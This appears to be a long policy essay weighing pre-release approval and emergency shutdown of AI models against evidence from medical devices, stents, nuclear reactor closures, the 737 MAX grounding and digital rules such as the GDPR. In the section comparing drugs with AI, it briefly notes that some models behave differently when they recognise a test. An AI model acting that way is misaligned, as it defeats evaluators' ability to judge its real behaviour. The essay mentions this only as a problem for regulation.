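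Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, and Rogers's explanation is that companies became easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the Class II rules, but it lost this defence when its device moved to Class I. The evidence fits this account well. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, than at small ones, which can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. When the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not detectably change.

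The result supports replacing approval with liability, but only where companies can pay for the harm they cause. It also suggests that approval might make AI developers less careful if the law let them cite it in court. Congress could avoid this by stating that approval is no defence.

Rogers also finds that, on average, devices moved from Class III to Class II became safer if their type had existed for more than about 30 years, and less safe if it was newer. The dividing line for moves to Class I was about 63 years. These ages are rough, especially since the main analysis contains only 12 types that left Class III on the FDA's own initiative. But the pattern makes sense, because doctors and engineers learn over time how a device fails and write standards to prevent it.

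Libertarians who cite the study against AI regulation seldom mention this finding, even though ChatGPT appeared only in 2022 and developers are still discovering how frontier models fail. Rogers calls review before sale a "compelling approach" for risky and groundbreaking products, and studied only established products that the FDA considered relatively safe. In a Cato Institute brief based on an earlier draft, Rogers suggested that deregulating all 2,500 current types of Class II device might bring benefits of as much as $55 billion a year, but only a quarter of those types are old enough by the dividing line in the 2025 version.

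### How much testing is worth having?

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) estimated what patients gain from tests of coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked artery. In Europe, private certifiers checked that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, usually from a large randomised trial.

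European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, against 11 in the United States, and when a stent was eventually sold in both markets, they got it about ten months earlier. But they knew less about these stents. Companies had published trials for just a fifth of the stents sold only in Europe. A typical stent had been in trials with 1,313 patients when it reached the American market and 280 when it reached the European one.

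Grennan and Town looked at European hospitals to find out whether the extra testing told doctors anything useful. Some of the stents on sale there were also going through American trials. Over the following months, hospitals' use of those stents rose and became steadier, as one would expect if the trials were reassuring doctors. Use of stents that were not in trials neither rose nor became steadier.

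From this, Grennan and Town estimated the best length for a trial. Europe would have gained most by requiring another 16 or 17 months of testing, which would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies by about 4–6%. They could not statistically distinguish the FDA's actual policy from the best one. With no testing, about half as many patients would have received a stent, because doctors would not have trusted the products enough to use them. This is evidence against the idea that approval only shrinks a market. Europe was also benefiting from the stricter American testing without bearing its cost.

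The value of extra testing depends heavily on the product. Extra testing would have been worth almost nothing if new stents had varied half as much in quality, and it is also harder to justify when trials are more expensive. Both systems required safety tests, so the study doesn't measure the value of those tests. It also leaves out products that nobody developed because testing cost too much, which is the loss that Peltzman and Rogers emphasise. Europe has since tightened its rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation was based until recently on companies' own reports.

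European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened next. If they had learned as much from use as from trials, the extra trials would have been unnecessary and the total benefit up to 18% higher. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can record how people use it and may notice a fault within days. Compulsory incident reporting, which a bill in Congress already proposes, could therefore provide some of the value of testing with much less delay, though it would come too late for irreversible harm.

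### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Buyers can't judge the safety of a drug or an AI model by looking at it. The makers of both know more than their customers and profit from early release. An AI regulator could also make the same two errors as the FDA, approving a harmful product or holding back a useful one, and small firms would probably bear the heaviest costs of approval. Drugs and AI models are less alike in what officials would test.

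A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular condition, and the FDA decides whether the drug works for that condition. A general-purpose model has no particular use. The same system may write a poem, diagnose a rash and search a bank's software for flaws, and no agency could test every use. But the FDA doesn't control every use of a drug either, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. An AI agency could similarly test only for a few specific dangers. Anthropic's proposal takes this approach, with tests for four dangers and none for usefulness. Most of the drug studies measure the burden of proving effectiveness, so their figures probably overstate the burden of a narrow safety test.

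The time that review takes is a stronger objection. The FDA aims to decide on most drugs within ten months of an application, and Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to approve a new aircraft. Developers replace AI models within months. If a model leads the market for six months, a ten-month review would outlast its useful life, and even a 30-day review would take up a sixth of it. Developers can also retrain a model or connect it to new tools every week, whereas a drug remains the same chemical after approval. Officials would have to decide which changes need a new review. If every change did, a company might leave a known fault in place rather than wait for permission to fix it.

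AI also has no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. Lyons argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a model's behaviour depends on an almost unlimited range of requests, so a certificate of safety would offer false comfort. The June episode supports this, because Fable 5's safeguards failed after long testing. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which no drug can do. But Lyons is arguing against certifying a model as safe in general, and the FDA doesn't promise that even for drugs. It approves chemotherapy that makes patients very ill, because the benefits outweigh the harm. Requiring AI to be "proven safe", as Hassett put it, would be stricter than the FDA's standard for medicines. Testers can still measure whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, and it is useful to learn that it can, even though a failed attempt proves little.

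The FDA can also keep most unapproved medicines out of American pharmacies, but Castro points out that an AI regulator could not stop people from downloading foreign models with published weights.

Harm to strangers, however, makes the case for prior approval stronger for AI than for most medicines. Most medicines endanger mainly the patient who takes them, and libertarians can reasonably say that an informed adult should be free to accept that risk. An AI model can benefit strangers, for instance by finding a flaw in software they depend on, but someone whose bank account is hacked with its help never agreed to the risk. Philipson and colleagues, like Grennan and Town, measure benefits largely by what buyers choose or pay, so their methods would miss this kind of harm. Thalidomide is closer to the AI case than most drugs are, because the mothers chose to take it and their children suffered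 the worst injuries.

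## What happened when governments halted a technology already in use?

A shutdown order takes away something people already use, unlike a delay in approving a new drug, so its effects depend heavily on what they turn to instead. Governments have shut down nuclear reactors and grounded airliners, and the three cases below are among the closest parallels to an order to shut down an AI model.

| | Germany's reactors | Japan's reactors | Boeing 737 MAX |
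|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | The federal government | Officials who withheld permission to restart | National regulators, with China's first and America's among the last |
| Evidence | An accident in another country | An accident at one Japanese plant | Two crashes of the same new model |
| Length | Permanent, in stages from 2011 to 2023 | At least four years for most reactors | 20 months in the United States |
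| Replacement | Mostly coal, imported electricity and gas | Imported fossil fuels | Mostly older aircraft |
| Estimated effect | About 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution | About 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities over four years, in cold weather | An unknown number of crashes prevented |

### Germany closes its reactors

Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011. An earlier government had planned to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's coalition postponed the closures into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests over the following weeks. On 15 March the government took eight older reactors offline, officially for testing. In May it decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

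Nothing had changed at the German plants. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that nobody carried out a cost-benefit assessment to support the decision, but that the government expected it to be popular. The policy did prove popular, with 81% of Germans still supporting it in a 2015 survey.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how other power plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the other plants available. They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once under actual conditions and once assuming the closed reactors were still running at 80% of capacity. The difference between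 the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effects.

Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of this, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth. Using each plant's reported emissions and earlier estimates of the harm from power-station pollution, the economists calculated that the extra smoke killed about 1,100 people a year. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a standard figure for what people in Germany would pay to reduce their risk of dying:

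1,100 × $7.9 million = about $8.7 billion a year

Higher operating costs added $1.6 billion and carbon emissions $1.8 billion, bringing the total to about $12 billion a year. The benefit of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste came to $0.2 billion.

### How firm is the German estimate?

On data not used to train it, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in plants' average yearly output, but only 61% of the hourly variation. The method gives no ordinary margin of error, and the count of deaths depends on further assumptions about pollution. When the economists used readings from air-quality monitors instead of reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half, to $4.3 billion. They prefer the higher figure because the monitor method counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant and covers fewer pollutants.

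The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that accepts the study's overall conclusion, says that many air-pollution studies can't properly account for diseases that take years to develop. Individual deaths can't be traced to a reactor closure. Putting the same value on every death also leaves out how much longer each person would have lived.

Another difficulty is that the study compares the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running, although several would have closed during those years anyway under the earlier plan. If a later government would have gone back to that plan, the 2011 decision is responsible for less of the harm. The economists also tested whether the closures had encouraged Germany to build more wind and solar power, and found that this would lower the cost only to about $10.4 billion.

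The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, puts the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that this version uses data up to 2019 and that coal and imports still replaced most of the nuclear power. People who quote the study often use the older, higher figure. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, states as fact that the closures cost billions of dollars and killed thousands of people. Even at half the original estimate, the deaths would have reached the thousands by 2020, but they remain an estimate rather than a count.

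The conclusion survives most of these doubts, because a nuclear accident would have had to be very likely to justify the closures. The 2020 paper assumes that they removed 21 years of risk, and that an accident would have cost $750 billion, the highest estimate for Fukushima. At $12 billion a year, the closures cost about $250 billion in total:

$250 billion ÷ $750 billion = 33%

The closures would therefore break even only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over those years was about one in three. At the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the chance would need to be about 9%. But the paper cites an estimate that an accident at least as bad as Fukushima has a 50% chance of happening somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so even the 60-year figure implies only about a 1% chance of one there over 21 years. An accident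 in a crowded country could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the fallout out to sea, but it would have to cost about nine times as much for the closures to break even at €3 billion a year.

Jarvis and colleagues accept that a government can reasonably pay something extra to avoid a rare disaster, but they think only extreme risk aversion would justify paying this much. The closures also raised operating profits by 64% at hard-coal plants and 17% at plants burning lignite, a dirtier coal. The four big firms that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, which probably softened their opposition to the closures. An order against one AI developer would similarly send customers to its rivals, so officials should be wary when those rivals supply the evidence for the order.

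The government's legal position was also weak. A court in the state of Hesse ruled in 2013 that the first order was unlawful at the Biblis plant, partly because officials had not given its owner a hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the energy companies about €2.4 billion over the phase-out. No reactor reopened as a result of the ruling or the payment. The three-month suspension had become permanent, which broadly fits Robert Higgs's ratchet argument, although in this case most voters wanted it to be permanent.

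### Japan waits for new rules

Japan had far better reason than Germany to doubt its reactors. The accident had happened there, and a commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that it was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The whole fleet closed in stages rather than by a single order, as operators shut reactors one after another for routine inspections and officials withheld permission to restart them.

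Nuclear plants supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident, but within 14 months they supplied none, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. Two reactors ran again for about a year from mid-2012. The first reactor restarted under the new safety rules in August 2015, and only nine had restarted by 2019.

Japan has no power lines to other countries, so its utilities burned more imported fuel and raised household electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. In Germany, the closures raised wholesale prices by only about 4%, and wholesale prices make up roughly a quarter of a household's bill. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi investigated whether Japan's higher prices led people to heat their homes less and die of the cold.

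Their method relies on differences between regions. Some utilities had depended on nuclear power much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts. The economists first estimated how much people cut their electricity use when the price went up. They then estimated whether very cold weather killed more people at times and in places where electricity cost more. Their counterfactual is, in effect, the same weather with cheaper electricity. They attribute about 1,280 deaths to the higher prices between 2011 and 2014, in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national figure would be:

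1,280 ÷ 0.28 = about 4,600 deaths

They compare this with the toll of the accident itself. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to cause 130 eventually. The economists conclude that the halt probably killed more people than the accident did.

This comparison leaves out the risk that officials were trying to reduce. Closing the other reactors after Fukushima could only prevent another accident, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against the harm a second accident would have done, multiplied by its probability. The study doesn't estimate that. Most of the deaths from the accident came from the evacuation, which the government also ordered as a precaution. If better planning could have avoided those deaths, they are further evidence that precaution can kill, though nobody knows how many people would have died of radiation if they had stayed.

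The national figure is less certain than the one for the cities, because rural homes and residents differ from those in Osaka or Tokyo. But the study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which made up most of the cost in Germany. The government could also have prevented some of the harm without restarting reactors, for example by paying part of old people's winter heating bills.

Japan's heavy losses came from keeping nearly all its reactors idle during a review that took years, so they don't show that it was wrong to review the reactors after such an accident. Regulators could have started with the plants most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis and let the others run, though the public would have had to trust a regulatory system that had just failed.

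### Two crashes in five months

The 737 MAX was a new version of Boeing's most popular airliner. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Together the crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died searching for the first aircraft.

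Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was faulty, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. A day earlier, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to switch off power to the part of the tail that MCAS controlled.

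After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA reminded pilots how to handle the kind of failure involved and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency's risk analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials expected to have the new software long before then. The FAA's head of safety later told congressional investigators that he had not known about the analysis.

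China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second crash. Britain, Australia, Singapore and the European Union followed on 12 March, and some airlines in other countries stopped flying it. That evening the FAA still said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded the plane on the morning of 13 March. The same morning, Boeing showed the FAA that the two crashed flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from Ethiopia pointed to MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. The United States grounded the plane at three o'clock that afternoon.

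The order lasted until 18 November 2020, just over 20 months. Many people had expected a quick software repair, but engineers kept finding other problems. Some electrical wires ran too close together, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them as they were. A fault in the flight computer could have pushed the tail into a dangerous position. Workers had also left rags and tools in the fuel tanks of about half the undelivered planes that Boeing inspected.

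Grounding the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but the public lost much less. Only 387 of the planes were in service worldwide, 74 of them with U.S. airlines. Airlines cancelled some flights and flew others with older planes that had a much better safety record. Nobody can count how many crashes the grounding prevented, but a plane that had crashed twice in five months because of the same fault needed to stop flying until the fault was fixed. The more serious complaint is that regulators should have grounded it after the first crash, which would have saved the 157 people who died in the second.

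### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Much of it concerns authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who do part of the FAA's certification work. The FAA would need many more staff to do all of this work itself.

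The committee found several cases in which these employees had not told the FAA about important problems. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about bad data from the sensor. He did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to deal with them. In 2013 another had agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would attract less scrutiny and require less pilot training. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had called the results "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will react within four seconds. Boeing did not disclose the test, and no rule required it to.

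FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, which made matters worse. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. In February 2019, between the two crashes, a draft FAA review found that MCAS complied with all the regulations. This may be the most worrying detail, because it means a system with this fault could comply with the rules.

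The committee called the result "regulatory capture". One party's staff wrote the report, but it meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test than most accusations do, because it documents what Boeing did to avoid scrutiny as well as what Boeing gained. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture, which weakens oversight, corrosive capture. Congress shared responsibility because it had spent years encouraging the FAA to delegate more.

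Libertarians can fairly say that a government certificate made a dangerous plane look safe. But the largest American operators of the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying it until the government grounded it, even though a crash could have ruined their reputations, so the market did not stop it in time either. Having several regulators worked best. Officials in Beijing and London depended less on Boeing than those in Washington did, and their decisions to ground the plane left the FAA increasingly isolated. This is a reason to let more than one body test a frontier AI model.

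### What made the difference

The MAX halt addressed a specific fault. Investigators could identify the software, explain how it caused the crashes and say what Boeing had to change. Germany, by contrast, closed reactors of several designs because of an accident caused by a tsunami in Japan. Japan had a more specific reason to stop its own reactors, since they shared a regulator and a coastline with the plant that failed, but the risks still differed greatly from one plant to another.

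But regulators can't always wait for a full explanation. China grounded the MAX before anyone had read the Ethiopian flight recorders, and the FAA, which insisted on more data, was slower to reach the right decision. A short halt on good circumstantial evidence can be sensible if officials then have to confirm the defect or lift the order. The FAA did this in January 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery fires that killed nobody. The plane was carrying passengers again within about four months, with a redesigned battery system.

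A company also has a reason to repair a halted product if it can return the product to service. In August 2020 the FAA published for public comment a draft list of the changes that every MAX would need. German owners could do nothing to reopen their reactors, so there was no point in making them safer. Japanese owners could restart theirs, but the process was so slow that people went on paying higher electricity prices for years. The House kill-switch bill requires an incident before an order can be issued, as in the MAX case, but sets no test for lifting the order, as in Germany.

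Whether a halt reduces harm may depend most on what replaces the halted technology. Older 737s were safer than the MAX, but coal was deadlier than the reactors it replaced. A halt can also fail because the substitute is just as dangerous. The June order against Fable 5 probably failed this way, since attackers could use other public models.

The June order also caused less disruption than a later one might have, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could return to the models they had used the week before. An order against a model that hospitals and power companies had built into their systems over several years would be more like switching off 30% of Japan's electricity, especially if no rival could take over the work. To stop such a model safely, officials would have to make sure that its most important users had a tested backup long before any emergency.

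## Has regulation slowed innovation in digital technology?

When rules discourage companies from building new products, the harm is harder to see than when officials halt something people already use, because there is no record of what the public lost. Libertarians who think these losses are large usually point to the American internet, which became the world's most successful digital industry after the federal government chose in the 1990s to regulate it lightly.

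### What Washington decided

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. If a user posts a lie about a restaurant, the restaurant's owner can sue the user but generally not the website. The website can also remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. The protection has exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright.

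In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a statement of policy rather than a law. The administration wanted the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade, with any necessary rules kept predictable, minimal and simple. The government did not apply this approach everywhere. It was still restricting exports of strong encryption, and in 1998 Congress passed laws on children's privacy and online copyright, but people could launch a website without anyone's approval.

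The boom that followed is consistent with the libertarian account but does not prove it. Amazon and Netscape both started in 1994, before either decision. In 2000 the European Union gave websites a similar but weaker protection, making them not liable for users' illegal content until they know about it. Yet Europe produced no equivalent of Google or Facebook. Alibaba and Tencent grew large under Chinese censorship, though China also kept out many of their American rivals. Section 230 probably mattered a great deal to YouTube, which could hardly have checked every video for libel, and much less to Amazon's bookselling.

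Section 230 is also an awkward example for critics who want the courts to deal with harm from AI, because it took away people's right to sue.

### The cost of a late mobile phone

Cases in which a regulator delayed a particular product provide better evidence. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) reports that AT&T had mobile telephones ready for use in the early 1970s. The first American service opened only in late 1983, in Chicago. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates the airwaves, could not decide whether AT&T should run the service alone, stay out of it or face a competitor. Meanwhile, companies in Japan and Scandinavia offered mobile service using AT&T's invention. Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates the American delay at seven to ten years.

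To value those years, Hausman estimated what customers gain from having mobile phones at all. Someone who would pay $100 a month and is charged $49 gains $51. Prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas suggested that a 10% price rise would cut subscriptions by about 5%, a ratio of 0.51. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, customers' total gain equals their spending divided by twice that ratio. In 1996, 42 million subscribers spent about $586 each:

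42 million × $586 ÷ (2 × 0.51) = about $24 billion a year

Hausman's preferred demand curve gives about $50 billion. To estimate the loss in 1983, he imagined a market that was already ten years old and looked like the market of 1994, but with prices 50% higher. On that assumption, Americans lost $33.5 billion that year, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as great. He puts the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

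Two economists commented on the paper. Ariel Pakes trusted the lower figure more, because the preferred curve implies an infinite gain unless someone chooses a cutoff, but he still called the losses "staggering". Gregory Rosston, then at the FCC, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so few people could have afforded one in the 1970s. An earlier decision might also have created a monopoly, since the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 gave each area a single operator. These objections make the $100 billion total doubtful, but a loss of several billion dollars still seems likely.

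The FCC was dividing scarce airwaves among companies that could each gain by delaying a rival, not protecting anyone's safety. The case is therefore strongest as evidence against an approval process that has no deadline and lets competitors object, and much weaker as evidence against a 30-day safety test.

Regulation also delayed voice mail. AT&T applied in 1981 to offer it, but the FCC and then a federal court kept the local telephone companies out of the business until 1988. The FCC feared that the companies would subsidise voice mail from ordinary telephone bills. Hausman estimates that the ban cost customers about $1 billion a year and complains that the FCC never compared this loss with the harm it feared. Rosston suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission partly to make the companies open their networks to competitors. Open networks might have been worth more to the public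 than voice mail, but libertarians fear that officials with licensing power will use it in this way, refusing permission for one thing to obtain another.

*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that after Indiana loosened its control of telephone companies' profits, the rate of new services tripled and approval delays almost vanished. But this effect was measured in only one state, and counting new services doesn't show how much customers valued them.

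### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union on 25 May 2018. It lets people see, correct and erase the data that companies hold about them, and restricts what companies may do with the data without consent. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by about a third during 2018. Hardly anyone used the apps that disappeared, so the economists worry more about the drop in new launches, which fell by 47.2% after GDPR took effect. Because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40%.

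It is hard to show that the law caused this, because Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 38% to 50% of apps from developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. The economists think the law had effects worldwide, but a cause unrelated to Europe would produce much the same figures.

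Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that apps disappeared because Google was clearing outdated apps and copies out of its store on a large scale for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day in late March, nearly two months before the law took effect, and the total in Apple's store did not fall in the same way. This explanation is convincing for many of the lost apps but weaker for new launches, which also fell by about half in Apple's store, though Apple had begun its own campaign against copied and template-made apps in 2017.

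Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had left the business could not answer, so the survey understates the effect. The survey is still good evidence that the law discouraged some apps, but weak evidence that it eliminated half of all new ones.

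### Was the privacy worth it?

Janßen and colleagues calculate that the fall in launches would eventually cost each user $28.74 a year. They set against this the value of better privacy. The average app went from requesting 1.42 sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, to requesting 1.32. Earlier studies valued each permission at up to $2.50 a year, and people use about 45 apps:

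45 × 0.10 × $2.50 = $11.25 a year

By these figures, users lost more from the law than they gained. But the economists calculated the $28.74 loss by assuming that developers can't predict an app's success at all. Their data suggest that developers can predict it slightly, and allowing for this reduces the loss by nearly half, to about $16. The economists also have little confidence in their dollar estimate of what users gain from apps, because they found no reliable way to measure how demand responds to price.

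The $11.25 figure probably leaves out much of the law's benefit. It covers what an app asks to see on a phone, but not whether the company later sells the data, loses it to thieves or deletes it on request. People also can't pay for privacy they have no way to check. Janßen and colleagues decline to say whether Europe should have passed the law.

### Where investors put their money

Venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, provides a better comparison because investors fund similar companies in Europe and America. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in the two regions before and after the law took effect. The final version of the paper, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, found that the monthly number of deals for EU companies fell 26.1% relative to the number for American companies,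 according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

This kind of comparison can exaggerate the loss. If Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and investors moved ten from Europe to America, Europe would lose 10% of its deals but end up with 18% fewer than America, 90 against 110. The economists found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world, which suggests that deals moving to America don't explain most of the result. However, the data end less than a year after the law took effect, and the fall was largest in the first six months, when companies and investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it.

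As a further check, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. Together the two studies are the strongest evidence here that a digital regulation reduced investment. But they measure the number of deals, and an investor who avoids a company that depends on misusing personal data may be doing what the law intended.

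### French companies that stop at 49

The most careful study of regulation and innovation, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, concerns French labour law. It examined about 182,000 companies from 1994 to 2007. Once a company had 50 employees, it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among many other duties. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share holding them dipped among companies with just under 50 employees.

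Companies of that size might differ in other ways, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports grew. If Chinese factories start buying many more valves, for example, a French valve maker would normally respond by developing better ones. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others to growing demand, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

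The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total loss. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Earlier versions of the paper put the loss at about 5% and 5.4%, so the estimate has been fairly stable. But nobody has observed France without these rules, so the total, unlike the dip below 50 employees, depends on the model.

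The rules reduced minor inventions but had no detectable effect on patents that later inventors cited heavily, perhaps because a company with an important idea will accept the cost of crossing the threshold. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations*, a summary for general readers by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), adds that the rules could still be worth having if people value job security highly enough.

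The study is relevant to AI mainly because of its threshold. A software company earning $490 million a year from AI might similarly hesitate to cross the $500 million threshold in the House kill-switch bill, but a company that expects its next model to earn billions probably would not.

### Can rules prompt innovation?

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can make companies more inventive. A factory that has to cut its pollution may find it was throwing away valuable chemicals, and recovering them may save more than the new equipment costs. Porter thought this worked best when the government set the target and let companies choose how to meet it.

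Economists usually distinguish two versions of Porter's hypothesis. In the weak version, a rule leads companies to invent ways of complying with it. In the strong version, these inventions also leave the companies better off than they were without the rule. Later studies of environmental regulation have mostly supported the weak version, but their findings on the strong one are mixed. Sceptics ask why a company would need a law to make it look for savings. Porter answered that managers have limited time and overlook many opportunities.

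The digital and French evidence fits the weak version at best. New apps asked for fewer sensitive permissions after the GDPR, although part of the decline had begun earlier. French labour rules shifted patents toward machines that replace workers. This was a kind of innovation, but it served to avoid the rules and was presumably not what their supporters wanted. In AI, the filter that Anthropic trained during the June shutdown dealt with the reported weakness but had some drawbacks for its customers.

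Researchers also disagree about how labour law affects innovation. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in American states that made it harder to fire people. Employees may put more effort into new ideas if their employer can't take the ideas and then fire them. Griffith and Macartney compared countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical inventions but not minor ones, the opposite of the French result. A single percentage for the effect of regulation on innovation would therefore mean little.

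### Bradford's other explanations

In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that Europe was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). European companies do lag behind American ones. They account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American companies, as Bradford (2024) notes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*.

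Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, instead blames Europe's fragmented market. A start-up in Lisbon that wants to sell across the EU faces many languages and national laws, while one in Denver starts with a market of more than 300 million people. She also argues that European companies find it harder to raise large sums from investors, that bankruptcy law in much of Europe discourages risky projects by punishing founders who fail, and that America has done more to attract talented immigrants.

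By her own figures, 14 of the world's 100 leading private start-ups worth over $1 billion in January 2024 were European. Six of those were British, although Britain has far fewer people than the EU and kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a country's investors and universities matter a good deal even under the same privacy law.

Bradford's argument is strong against the claim that regulation explains the whole gap, because Google and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect in 2018. But her argument doesn't explain the findings of the venture capital studies. Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws did not suddenly change in May 2018, so they can't easily explain why investment fell then. The causes she cites also overlap with regulation more than she acknowledges. If privacy rules put off American investors, regulation is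 one reason European companies have trouble raising money.

### Evidence from AI itself

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products.

| Product | First American launch | EU launch | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms |

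Apple's delay is the easiest to interpret. Mac owners in the EU could use its AI features from October 2024, and the Digital Markets Act applied to Apple's iPhone software but not to its Mac software, so the law, or Apple's quarrel with the EU over it, probably caused the iPhone delay. But the iPhone launch came in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so an earlier launch would have been of little use to many Europeans. A company that wants a rule changed also has a reason to delay a launch so that its customers notice the rule.

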